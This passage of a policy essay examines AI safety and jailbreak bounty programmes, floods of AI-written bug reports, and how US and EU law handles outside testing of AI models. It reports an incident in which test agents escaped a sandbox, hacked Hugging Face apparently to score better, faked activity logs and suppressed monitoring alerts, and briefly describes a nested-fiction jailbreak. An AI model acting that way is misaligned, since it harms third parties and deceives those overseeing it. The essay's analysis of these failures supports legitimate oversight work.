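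The newer safety bounty, which covers hijacked agents and other abuse, has rewarded very few reports. It had rewarded two within days of its public launch in March 2026. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, put the total at six, with a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the post, was that OpenAI's systems were mostly robust. But too few people might have known about the programme, or OpenAI might have been interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why.

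The biology bounties have produced even less public evidence. In the round for GPT-5.5, which opened in April 2026, OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five. Participants' non-disclosure agreements covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). OpenAI made the programme permanent in July and doubled the reward, but its announcement gave no results from earlier rounds. The increase may mean that nobody had won the smaller reward, or just that OpenAI wanted more applicants.

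A count of rewarded reports is hard to interpret without the number rejected. If OpenAI rewarded 409 of 800 reports, researchers would have a decent chance of payment. If it rewarded 409 of 40,000, either most reports were worthless or OpenAI was dismissing good ones, and readers would need the reasons for rejection to tell which.

The counts also omit how long repairs took. In 2023 OpenAI's bounty page gave an average of two hours for accepting or rejecting a report, but that doesn't show how quickly the company fixed the flaws. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how long each universal jailbreak kept working after someone reported it, which may matter more to users than the number of jailbreaks.

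### Strong defences or too few testers?

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that a system is secure. The strength of that evidence depends on who tried and whether the reward made it worth their time.

When a lab improves its defences, it must also raise its bounties or it will lose testers. Suppose it offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and a skilled tester thinks she has a 20% chance of finding one in 100 hours. Her expected reward is $5,000, or $50 an hour. If she can earn $60 an hour doing ordinary security work, the bounty is a bad deal for her, even though the defences are weak. If the lab then improves its filters and her chance falls to 2%, her expected reward drops to $5 an hour. The lab would have to offer $300,000 to match her usual pay.

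We can use the same odds to compare two labs:

| | Lab with weak filters | Lab with strong filters |
|---|---|---|
| Each tester's chance of success in 100 hours | 20% | 2% |
| Number of testers | 3 | 35 |
| Total hours | 300 | 3,500 |
| Chance that nobody succeeds | 0.8³ ≈ 51% | 0.98³⁵ ≈ 49% |

Each lab has about an even chance of getting to announce that nobody found a universal jailbreak. If they also published the hours of testing, readers would know the second lab's result was much better evidence. These numbers are invented, and real testers differ in skill and learn from each other, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figures.

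Even thousands of hours without a success leave a good deal of doubt. By a standard rule of thumb, if nobody succeeds in *N* hours, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* per hour (at 95% confidence). For the 4,720 hours of the 2024 round, that upper limit is one universal jailbreak in roughly 1,600 hours, or about a month of full-time work for ten people. The 4,720 figure is itself an estimate based partly on testers' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

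The pay in Anthropic's early rounds was modest. The 2024 bounty paid an average of about $20 per hour of testing, excluding almost $3,000 paid for answering surveys. The public demonstration averaged about $15 per hour, and all of that money went to four winning entries. Many people probably took part for the challenge or the reputation as well as the money. A non-disclosure agreement reduces the benefit to reputation, because testers get less credit for a winning jailbreak they can't show anyone.

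Labs could improve the odds for testers without raising the top reward. Cunningham and colleagues found that giving participants sample questions with the marking criteria made testing more efficient. A lab could also pay a few experts by the hour, whether or not they succeed, which would keep people looking after the easy flaws have been found.

### How AI-written reports strain triage

With AI tools, submitting a report takes very little effort. Suppose someone uses a model to generate 100 reports in two hours, and one of them is valid and earns $500. The sender makes $250 an hour and has no financial reason to weed out the other 99. If reviewers need half an hour for each report, they spend 50 hours to find one flaw.

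On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

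*Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) points out that Google warned in March about reports of minor or imaginary bugs while praising AI for making bug hunting faster. The two positions are consistent because an engineer who checks a model's suggestions before acting on them can find real flaws with a tool that produces mostly junk for someone who forwards everything.

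GitHub has kept its public bounty programme open but narrowed it. In spring 2026 it urged researchers to build a working proof of concept before submitting, and changed how it rewards low-risk findings. In July, with its queue still growing, GitHub (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only tier for researchers with a record of good reports, who get higher payments and faster replies.

Asking for a working proof of concept is the better remedy, because it shifts the work of checking back to the sender and doesn't depend on who the sender is. If an AI-written exploit works, the flaw is real and the company should want to know about it. This is harder to apply to model behaviour, which varies from run to run.

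Companies can also use AI to review the reports. In Anthropic's public demonstration, an automated grader decided whether answers were detailed enough, and Anthropic later calculated that rerunning it with corrections would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes. But that grader had eight fixed questions and sample answers to compare against, while a bounty reviewer may get a report about anything. People can also fool graders. In the 2024 round, the most successful participants mostly exploited the marking scheme, by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by getting answers so long that they picked up points through length alone. A bot also wrongly dismissed Tenable's report about Claude Code's GitHub tool.

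Closing a public channel hurts careful outsiders as well as careless ones. Someone who finds a serious flaw in Google's open-source code can try another of its programmes, such as the cloud bounty if the flaw affects a cloud product, and Google also pays for improvements to the code. But a researcher who finds a flaw and doesn't know how to fix it may have nowhere to claim a reward, and may stop looking.

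Closing a bounty programme would be a worse loss for a hosted model than for open-source code, because a researcher can't download the model and test it on her own computer. She could lose her permission to test as well as the reward.

Invitation-only tiers leave the public queue open but make it harder for newcomers to do well. Newcomers must build a record in that queue, where replies are slower and the pay is lower, and the company decides when the record is good enough. GitHub says it still values good reports from new researchers. Even so, a company that relies on people it already knows may get the same kinds of findings year after year.

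By contrast, OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary security flaws in November 2026, Pogorelec reported. Higher rewards should attract more skilled researchers, but they also make mass submission more profitable, so OpenAI may need stricter initial checks if it wants to keep the programme open to everyone.

### What no public bounty can reach

A member of the public can test only what a company has made available. In its private rounds, Anthropic let accepted testers try filters it had not yet released, but even they couldn't examine a model during training or watch the agents that a lab's own staff use.

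Some of the most serious failures may happen during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm without a malicious user, during development as well as after release.

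OpenAI later built tests based on the break-in, with very hard hacking tasks and tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Outsiders couldn't have made this comparison through a bounty because they didn't have access to the unguarded version of Sol or the unreleased Astra.

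Bounties also reward people for making a system fail on demand, which suits jailbreaks and software flaws better than failures that nobody provoked. An agent that exceeds its instructions once in 100,000 tasks may never do so in front of a tester, but a lab running millions of tasks could find examples in its logs. The same is true of small biases spread over many users, which are common among reported AI incidents, though few programmes accept reports of them. Finding such failures requires access to the lab's records, which outsiders can get only if the lab allows it or a law requires it.

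## Do company rules replace public regulation or support it?

Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to require some outside scrutiny of AI labs, but they have mostly let the companies decide how to treat independent researchers. Company rules could replace public regulation if they worked well enough to make a law unnecessary, or if they led lawmakers to believe the problem was already being handled. The rules support regulation when a law builds on them, for instance by requiring a company to keep its published promises.

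### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

In pure self-regulation, a company or industry writes its own rules, checks its own compliance and decides what happens when it breaks them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described an alternative they called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own operations and submits them to a public regulator, which approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff then do most of the inspecting, and the regulator checks that they do it properly. Approved rules are legally binding, so the state can punish a company for breaking them.

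Self-regulation is attractive because a company knows its own operations better than a regulator does and can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law. But Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that companies would try to write rules that were easy to satisfy, and that compliance staff might give in to their bosses. They also thought self-regulation worked best when the regulator could impose stricter regulation if it failed.

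Amit Elazari, the legal scholar who reviewed bounty terms before ChatGPT existed, described them as private ordering, the use of contracts to set rules that a legislature might otherwise have set. Researchers can't negotiate these terms. The terms have more force than most private rules because they help determine whether a researcher's testing is a crime. If the company breaks the terms, the researcher can usually only complain or bring a costly lawsuit.

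These theories suggest three tests of whether a company's programme is more than self-regulation:

- Does a law require the company to have it?
- Does anyone outside the company check how it works?
- Does the company face a penalty if it fails?

A programme that passes all three tests is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, if the outside body can also reject weak rules. The labs' bounties mostly fail all three because the companies opened them voluntarily, nobody outside reviews their decisions, and a company that treats a researcher unfairly risks little beyond bad publicity.

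### What companies did after promising bounties to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, including through bounties. They intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. No law required the commitments, the White House set up no way to monitor them, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring them.

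In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the rest. Since about half the answers were yes, two people guessing in those proportions would have agreed about half the time, so the scoring involved a good deal of judgement.

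The 16 companies averaged 53% overall but only 34% on the commitment to reporting by outsiders, which had two parts: setting up bounties or contests, and including AI systems in existing bounties. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got full marks on it, five companies got half, and the other eight got nothing. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence that it was keeping its promise, but got no credit because it didn't specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. Half of the 16 companies showed that outsiders had tested their models.

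A company could have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it, which is a serious problem for some of the scores, such as those on protecting a model from theft. It is less serious for bounties, which don't work unless researchers know about them. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the scores, had also campaigned for a safe harbour, though the team published its evidence for each score so that readers could check it.

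The scores may overstate how well companies treated researchers. OpenAI got full marks for 2024, when its bug bounty still excluded jailbreaks. The scores also didn't measure whether a company judged reports fairly or let researchers publish.

It is hard to tell how much the commitments changed what companies do. Anthropic cited them when it expanded its jailbreak bounty in 2024, which is some evidence of an effect. The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. But Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did differently as a result.

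### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, points out that the Act doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. The details are in a Code of Practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

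Under that chapter, companies must have independent outsiders evaluate a model for serious risks unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The industry objected that this requirement went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

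The chapter also includes protections much like the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues had asked for. After a model's release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

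This promise improves on the labs' public rules. Anthropic's public bounty, for example, sets no deadline for allowing publication, and its safe harbour doesn't protect researchers' accounts. But the Code allows longer delays when publication would materially increase a serious risk, as it might with a jailbreak for biological weapons. Each company also chooses its evaluators, though it must publish its criteria. A student who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account probably can't rely on the promise.

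The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the AI Act since August 2026, but breaking the Code isn't automatically a breach of the Act. The Commission's AI Office receives the companies' safety frameworks and reports, though it doesn't have to approve them before a release. The arrangement is therefore fairly close to enforced self-regulation, but without the power of approval that Ayres and Braithwaite considered important.

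Europe has gone further for ordinary software flaws. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty covers apps and programming tools sold in the EU and the remote systems they depend on, but generally not services that people use only through a website.

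A researcher's report doesn't by itself trigger this duty, because someone with malicious intent must already have exploited the flaw. Most bounty reports will therefore still go only to the company. But from December 2027, makers of these products must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and publish information about the flaws they fix. The second requirement could help with Aonan Guan's complaint that several companies fixed flaws in their AI programming tools without issuing an advisory. It doesn't require companies to pay for reports, and it is a poor fit for jailbreaks, which usually involve no flaw that users need to patch.

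### What the American states require

California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. All four require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The table compares these laws with the European ones. A dash means the table gives no detail.

| Law | Duty about outside testing | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
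|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software products have a disclosure policy | National authorities | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for the rest |
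| California SB 53 | Developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators | The attorney general, with no required audit | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators | State officials, with no required audit | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Outside auditors and the attorney general | $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
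| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | – | – | – | October 2026 |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. California's full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million. A company that broke California's law many times would owe more, but someone would have to discover each violation.

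Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something officials can monitor and enforce. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law lets companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies power to verify their claims. But ARI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so officials would have to rely on press reports, tips from employees and their own suspicions.

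ARI is right about routine checks, but outsiders can use what companies publish to challenge them. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on losing control of its models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that this might breach SB 53. Before the law, the group could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments.

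Developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are useful because no bounty covers internal use. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents directly to Cal OES, so outside researchers have somewhere to report them besides the company. However, the law defines these incidents so narrowly that an ordinary jailbreak wouldn't qualify.

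The reports are also mostly secret. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the agency's own reports to the legislature must omit details that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. It is reasonable to keep a working attack secret, but this secrecy means the public must rely on officials to notice a pattern in the incidents.

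### Why duties on labs may lead them to block researchers

None of the state laws protects an outsider who tests in good faith. In August 2026, disclose.io, the group whose template terms OpenAI adopted, reviewed ten measures in seven states, including the four that had become law. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, it found that none made researchers liable, but none had a safe harbour for authorised security research using a frontier model. Several mention good faith, but only in connection with companies' statements or employees who report wrongdoing.

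disclose.io worries about an indirect effect. The laws that name cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk require a developer to explain how it will reduce that risk. The developer therefore adds safeguards to its models, which block honest testers along with attackers. The legal thresholds are very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage in California's law and those modelled on it. No authorised test comes close to that, but a filter has to judge a request long before anyone knows how much damage will follow.

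The laws also add to the labs' incentive to block too much, because a developer that lets an attacker through may have broken its own framework and could face a penalty. The federal standards agency, NIST, acknowledged in draft guidance that misuse is hard to tell apart from security research without more context. It suggested, among other things, giving verified organisations access first, much as the labs' trusted-access programmes do, which would probably leave independent researchers waiting longest.

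Disclose.io admits it is inferring that state laws will make the filters stricter. The labs were blocking hacking requests before any of these laws existed, and most of the laws are too new to have had much effect. The claim is plausible, but disclose.io campaigns for researchers' rights, and comparing blocked requests before and after the laws would provide much better evidence.

The laws' definitions of a cyberattack could make the problem better or worse. A Michigan bill refers to an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't mention whether the target's owner agreed to it. The definitions in California, New York and Illinois refer to a model that carries out an attack without meaningful human oversight. That clearly excludes a test directed by a person, but it might include an authorised test that an agent runs overnight.

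Connecticut's definition is better for researchers because it covers only access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization". An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, even if an agent runs it alone. The access must also impair the integrity or availability of data or a system, so the definition might not cover an intruder who only copied files. Lawmakers elsewhere should close that gap if they adopt the definition.

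Even in Connecticut, a lab can still block an authorised test. disclose.io suggests adding a sentence to each law stating that nothing in it requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorised to test. A lab's lawyers could cite that sentence when an auditor asked why the model answers such requests, though it wouldn't force the lab to help anyone.

### What Congress might change

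On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Large developers would have to disclose information about their models and obtain audits from designated "Independent Verification Organizations", according to Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI: The Washington Report*. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the federal government, according to ClearanceJobs. The draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, a basis in law and $100 million a year.

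In exchange, the draft would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The sponsors hadn't formally introduced it by early July. The draft would require an audit, which California's and New York's own laws do not, but it could also suspend much of what the states have passed. The rival FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would also override state rules, and disclose.io found no protection for security research in it.

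A narrower bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, may matter more to people who find flaws in models. It would set up a voluntary national programme for reporting AI flaws, with a database run by a public agency. A House committee approved it 35–0 in June. The database could record failures that the CVE catalogue leaves out, but a lab could still decline to take part.

For now, federal testing before release is also voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement.

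### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, apparently to do better on the test. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

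The labs' bounties played no part in discovering any of this, because the test was internal. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

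The labs' safeguards also hindered the response. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked them, so they used a model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI, by contrast, had switched off similar filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its role five days later. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, investigate. The investigators learned far more than a bounty could have revealed, including that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity from 26 June, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident.

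OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an account that the law may not have required. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI's account is weak evidence that a lab would voluntarily disclose a failure nobody else had noticed. Mission Local also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not previously disclosed.

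#### Why the reporting laws didn't apply

Only California's law was in force at the time. In August, an official at the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why, and also covers New York and Illinois, whose laws define a reportable incident identically.

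Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, from bodily injury upward. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The second condition was probably easy to meet, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. It was harder to say in July, when little was public, whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. METR's later finding about faked logs makes deception more likely. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

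Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a company or official may need a full investigation to know whether these conditions apply, even though the report is meant to start one. They would require a report whenever an incident was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or exposed a failure of safety or security. A company might have to send many more reports under that rule, so Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the work by allowing short notices at first and periodic reports for less urgent events.

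Officials would have learned little even from a reportable incident, because the laws require little more than a date and a brief description. The European rules are broader. CSIS lists a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code of Practice. It is less clear how that rule applies to an attack that starts inside a lab's own test.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in, though he has an interest in saying so. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's sandbox was weak, but a yearly audit could have missed a problem that developed over a few weeks.

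#### What the lawsuit adds

California also had powers beyond SB 53. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can require OpenAI to hand over records it withheld from METR and Redwood. Members of Congress had also asked OpenAI for records, with little success.

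Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, though the state can also use the unfair-competition law to sue over breaches of other laws. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

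The case lets the state test OpenAI's account, with real consequences if the state wins. But it came four months after the break-in, and a court may take years to decide it. The federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so it probably wouldn't prevent similar suits.

Bonta also relied on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A court should be able to use such evidence. But if only the labs that publish their failures get sued over them, the others will learn to publish less. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem because a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by staying quiet.

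### Do company promises keep stricter laws away?

The best evidence that company rules crowd out public ones is how the American bills changed before they became law. CSIS found that the strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice passed. Lawmakers removed required outside evaluations from both California's and New York's bills before the governors signed them. If companies can cap what a law demands through their own practices, they have taken over much of the regulator's job even after the law passes.

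Opening a bounty also costs a company little, and the company can cite it when a lawmaker proposes audits. After the break-in, even some of the lawmakers behind the state bills turned to self-regulation. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), Wiener and two colleagues from New York and Illinois asked the labs to agree on an industry-wide safety pact.

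The best argument that company rules don't prevent public regulation is that the laws came anyway. Companies made their promises to the White House in 2023, and within three years four states had passed laws on the same subject. Illinois requires annual audits, which go well beyond a bounty. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). CSIS attributes the removal of outside evaluations to industry opposition, and the companies would presumably have opposed them even without a bounty to point to. The record doesn't show that anyone voted against an audit because a lab already paid for bug reports.

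### Do the laws make company rules better?

The opposite view is that private rules and public law serve different purposes. A state agency couldn't have found and checked the hundreds of flaws that OpenAI has rewarded people for reporting, and a bounty can't force a company to hand over its records. A law can also turn a company's promise into an obligation. The Midas Project's complaint and part of Bonta's lawsuit both depend on OpenAI's published commitments. Europe's Code of Practice does the most for outside testers, because it limits retaliation and publication delays while leaving the company to run the programme.

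However, the American laws enforce few promises that matter to independent researchers. They don't determine what outsiders may test, who acted in good faith, which reports count, when researchers may publish or who gets access to the models. If OpenAI wrongly rejected a serious jailbreak report, the researcher would have no clear claim under any of the four state laws. Company rules still mostly take the place of regulation for research on model behaviour in the United States, while law and company programmes are starting to work together on ordinary software flaws in Europe.

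Making promises binding can also lead companies to promise less. Suppose one lab commits to answering every jailbreak report within five days and another commits to handling reports "appropriately". The first commitment is easier to break, so a lawyer at either company would recommend the second wording. KQED reported the Future of Life Institute's warning that many leading AI companies were quietly walking back safety commitments, though it is hard to know whether legal risk was the reason.

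A legal minimum would make vague promises less useful. A bill in New York, S 10456, would let a regulator set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and direct it to consult researchers. The regulator could then require developers to answer outside reports by a deadline, or ban them from suspending people for good-faith tests. The bill was still in committee in late August, and the current legislative session closes at the end of 2026.

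## Who else could decide?

Suppose a researcher plants text on a web page and finds that it hijacks a lab's browsing agent and two competitors' agents. The lab closes her report as a problem of model behaviour, and an automated system suspends her account because the tests looked like an attack. She wants a second opinion on the flaw, her account back and permission to publish, but the lab currently decides all three. Several other bodies could make some of these decisions, and some already do similar work.

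### Mediation by bounty platforms

A researcher who reported a flaw through HackerOne or Bugcrowd can ask the platform's staff to mediate. This is free and probably her quickest option, but the staff can't overrule the lab, which is the platform's customer.

The platform has some reason to be fair, because it needs skilled researchers, who would leave if it always sided with its customers. But losing one researcher would hurt it much less than losing OpenAI, and other researchers rarely hear how a private dispute ended.

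Labs could strengthen mediation by agreeing in advance to accept the platform's rulings on narrow questions, such as whether a report is a duplicate. They would risk little more than the price of a bounty. But mediation can't help someone who emailed a jailbreak to Anthropic instead of submitting it through HackerOne.

Another kind of intermediary buys flaws itself, so it doesn't rely on the lab's money. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, has bought flaws in other companies' software since 2005. It checks each flaw, reports it to the vendor, and normally publishes an advisory after 120 days even if there is no fix. Mozilla opened 0Din, a similar programme for AI models, in 2024. A lab can't deny a researcher payment under this arrangement, but the buyer can't authorise her to test the lab's systems or restore her account if the lab suspends it. The buyer also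 buys only what is useful to its own business.

### National coordination centres

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, funded mostly by the US government, has passed flaw reports between researchers and vendors since 1988. It is most useful when a vendor doesn't reply or a flaw affects several vendors. The researcher with the hijacked agents could send it one report, and its staff would contact all three labs and bring them into a shared discussion. By default, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendors have a fix.

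CERT/CC's main source of power is its disclosure deadline. It can't order a lab to fix a flaw, pay a bounty or reopen an account, but it will probably publish the flaw even if the lab ignores its messages.

CERT/CC has already handled jailbreaks this way. In April 2025 it published a note on two that worked, with almost the same wording, on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one, the user asked the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where its safeguards no longer applied. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own. The note shows that a public body can record a jailbreak even though OpenAI's CVE policy excludes such flaws. Publishing on a fixed deadline would be much riskier for a jailbreak that unlocked help with biological weapons, but CERT/CC can extend its deadline for especially serious threats.

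European Union law requires every member state to name a coordinator of this kind. Either side can ask it to act as a go-between. It helps negotiate when to publish, handles flaws that affect several organisations, and lets researchers report anonymously. In the Netherlands, researchers normally go to the system's owner first and turn to the National Cyber Security Centre if that fails.

Belgium's centre has a stronger role, because researchers who rely on the Belgian legal protection need its agreement before they publish. But this power restricts only researchers. A fairer version would also let the centre declare that a researcher had followed the rules, and require the lab to accept that as conclusive proof of good faith.

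### Approval by a regulator

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators rather than companies decide whether to approve researchers who apply for internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The researchers must be studying risks from these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulator is usually the one in the country where the company has its European base, which is Ireland for many of the big American platforms.

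Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

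Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025. The clearest results so far come from a separate rule, which requires platforms to share publicly available data without a regulator first approving each researcher. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made access to this data too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The fine shows that the law can be enforced, but it came two years after the Commission opened its case.

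Article 40 covers access to data, not permission to attack a system, so lawmakers would have to adapt it for AI testing. A regulator could approve the researcher and her methods, and the lab would then have to keep her account open unless she broke the conditions. She would still need a university or research institute behind her, which would exclude most freelance bug hunters. The 80 working days are also about 16 weeks, roughly the time OpenAI's biology bounty took to move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, so the regulator would have to approve a line of research instead of tests of a particular model.

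The same Act offers a useful precedent for handling suspended accounts. Regulators certify private bodies to hear users' appeals when a social-media platform suspends them or removes their posts. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform covers most of the cost. The rulings don't bind the platform, but a regulator has checked that the bodies making them are independent.

### A shared centre for AI flaws

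*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting system designed for AI. Its 34 authors included staff of both Bugcrowd and HackerOne. The proposal has three parts:

- **A standard flaw report.** Researchers would give every company the same basic information. Bugcrowd lists details of the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The report would also say which of the developer's policies the behaviour violates, so it could cover discrimination or dangerous advice as well as security flaws.
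- **Rules of engagement.** Companies would say clearly what researchers may test and protect those who stay within the limits from legal liability. Researchers would in turn have to avoid harm and respect privacy.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** It would send each report to everyone the flaw affects and manage the timing of publication.

The centre addresses a problem that separate company programmes can't. Cohen and Sherrets point out in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that a flaw in one model often works on others. The researcher with the hijacked agents currently has to file three reports under three sets of rules, and one lab's confidentiality terms might stop her from telling the other two. With a shared centre, she would file once. Cohen and Sherrets also want the centre to collect and analyse flaws, which would show whether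 the same weakness keeps returning.

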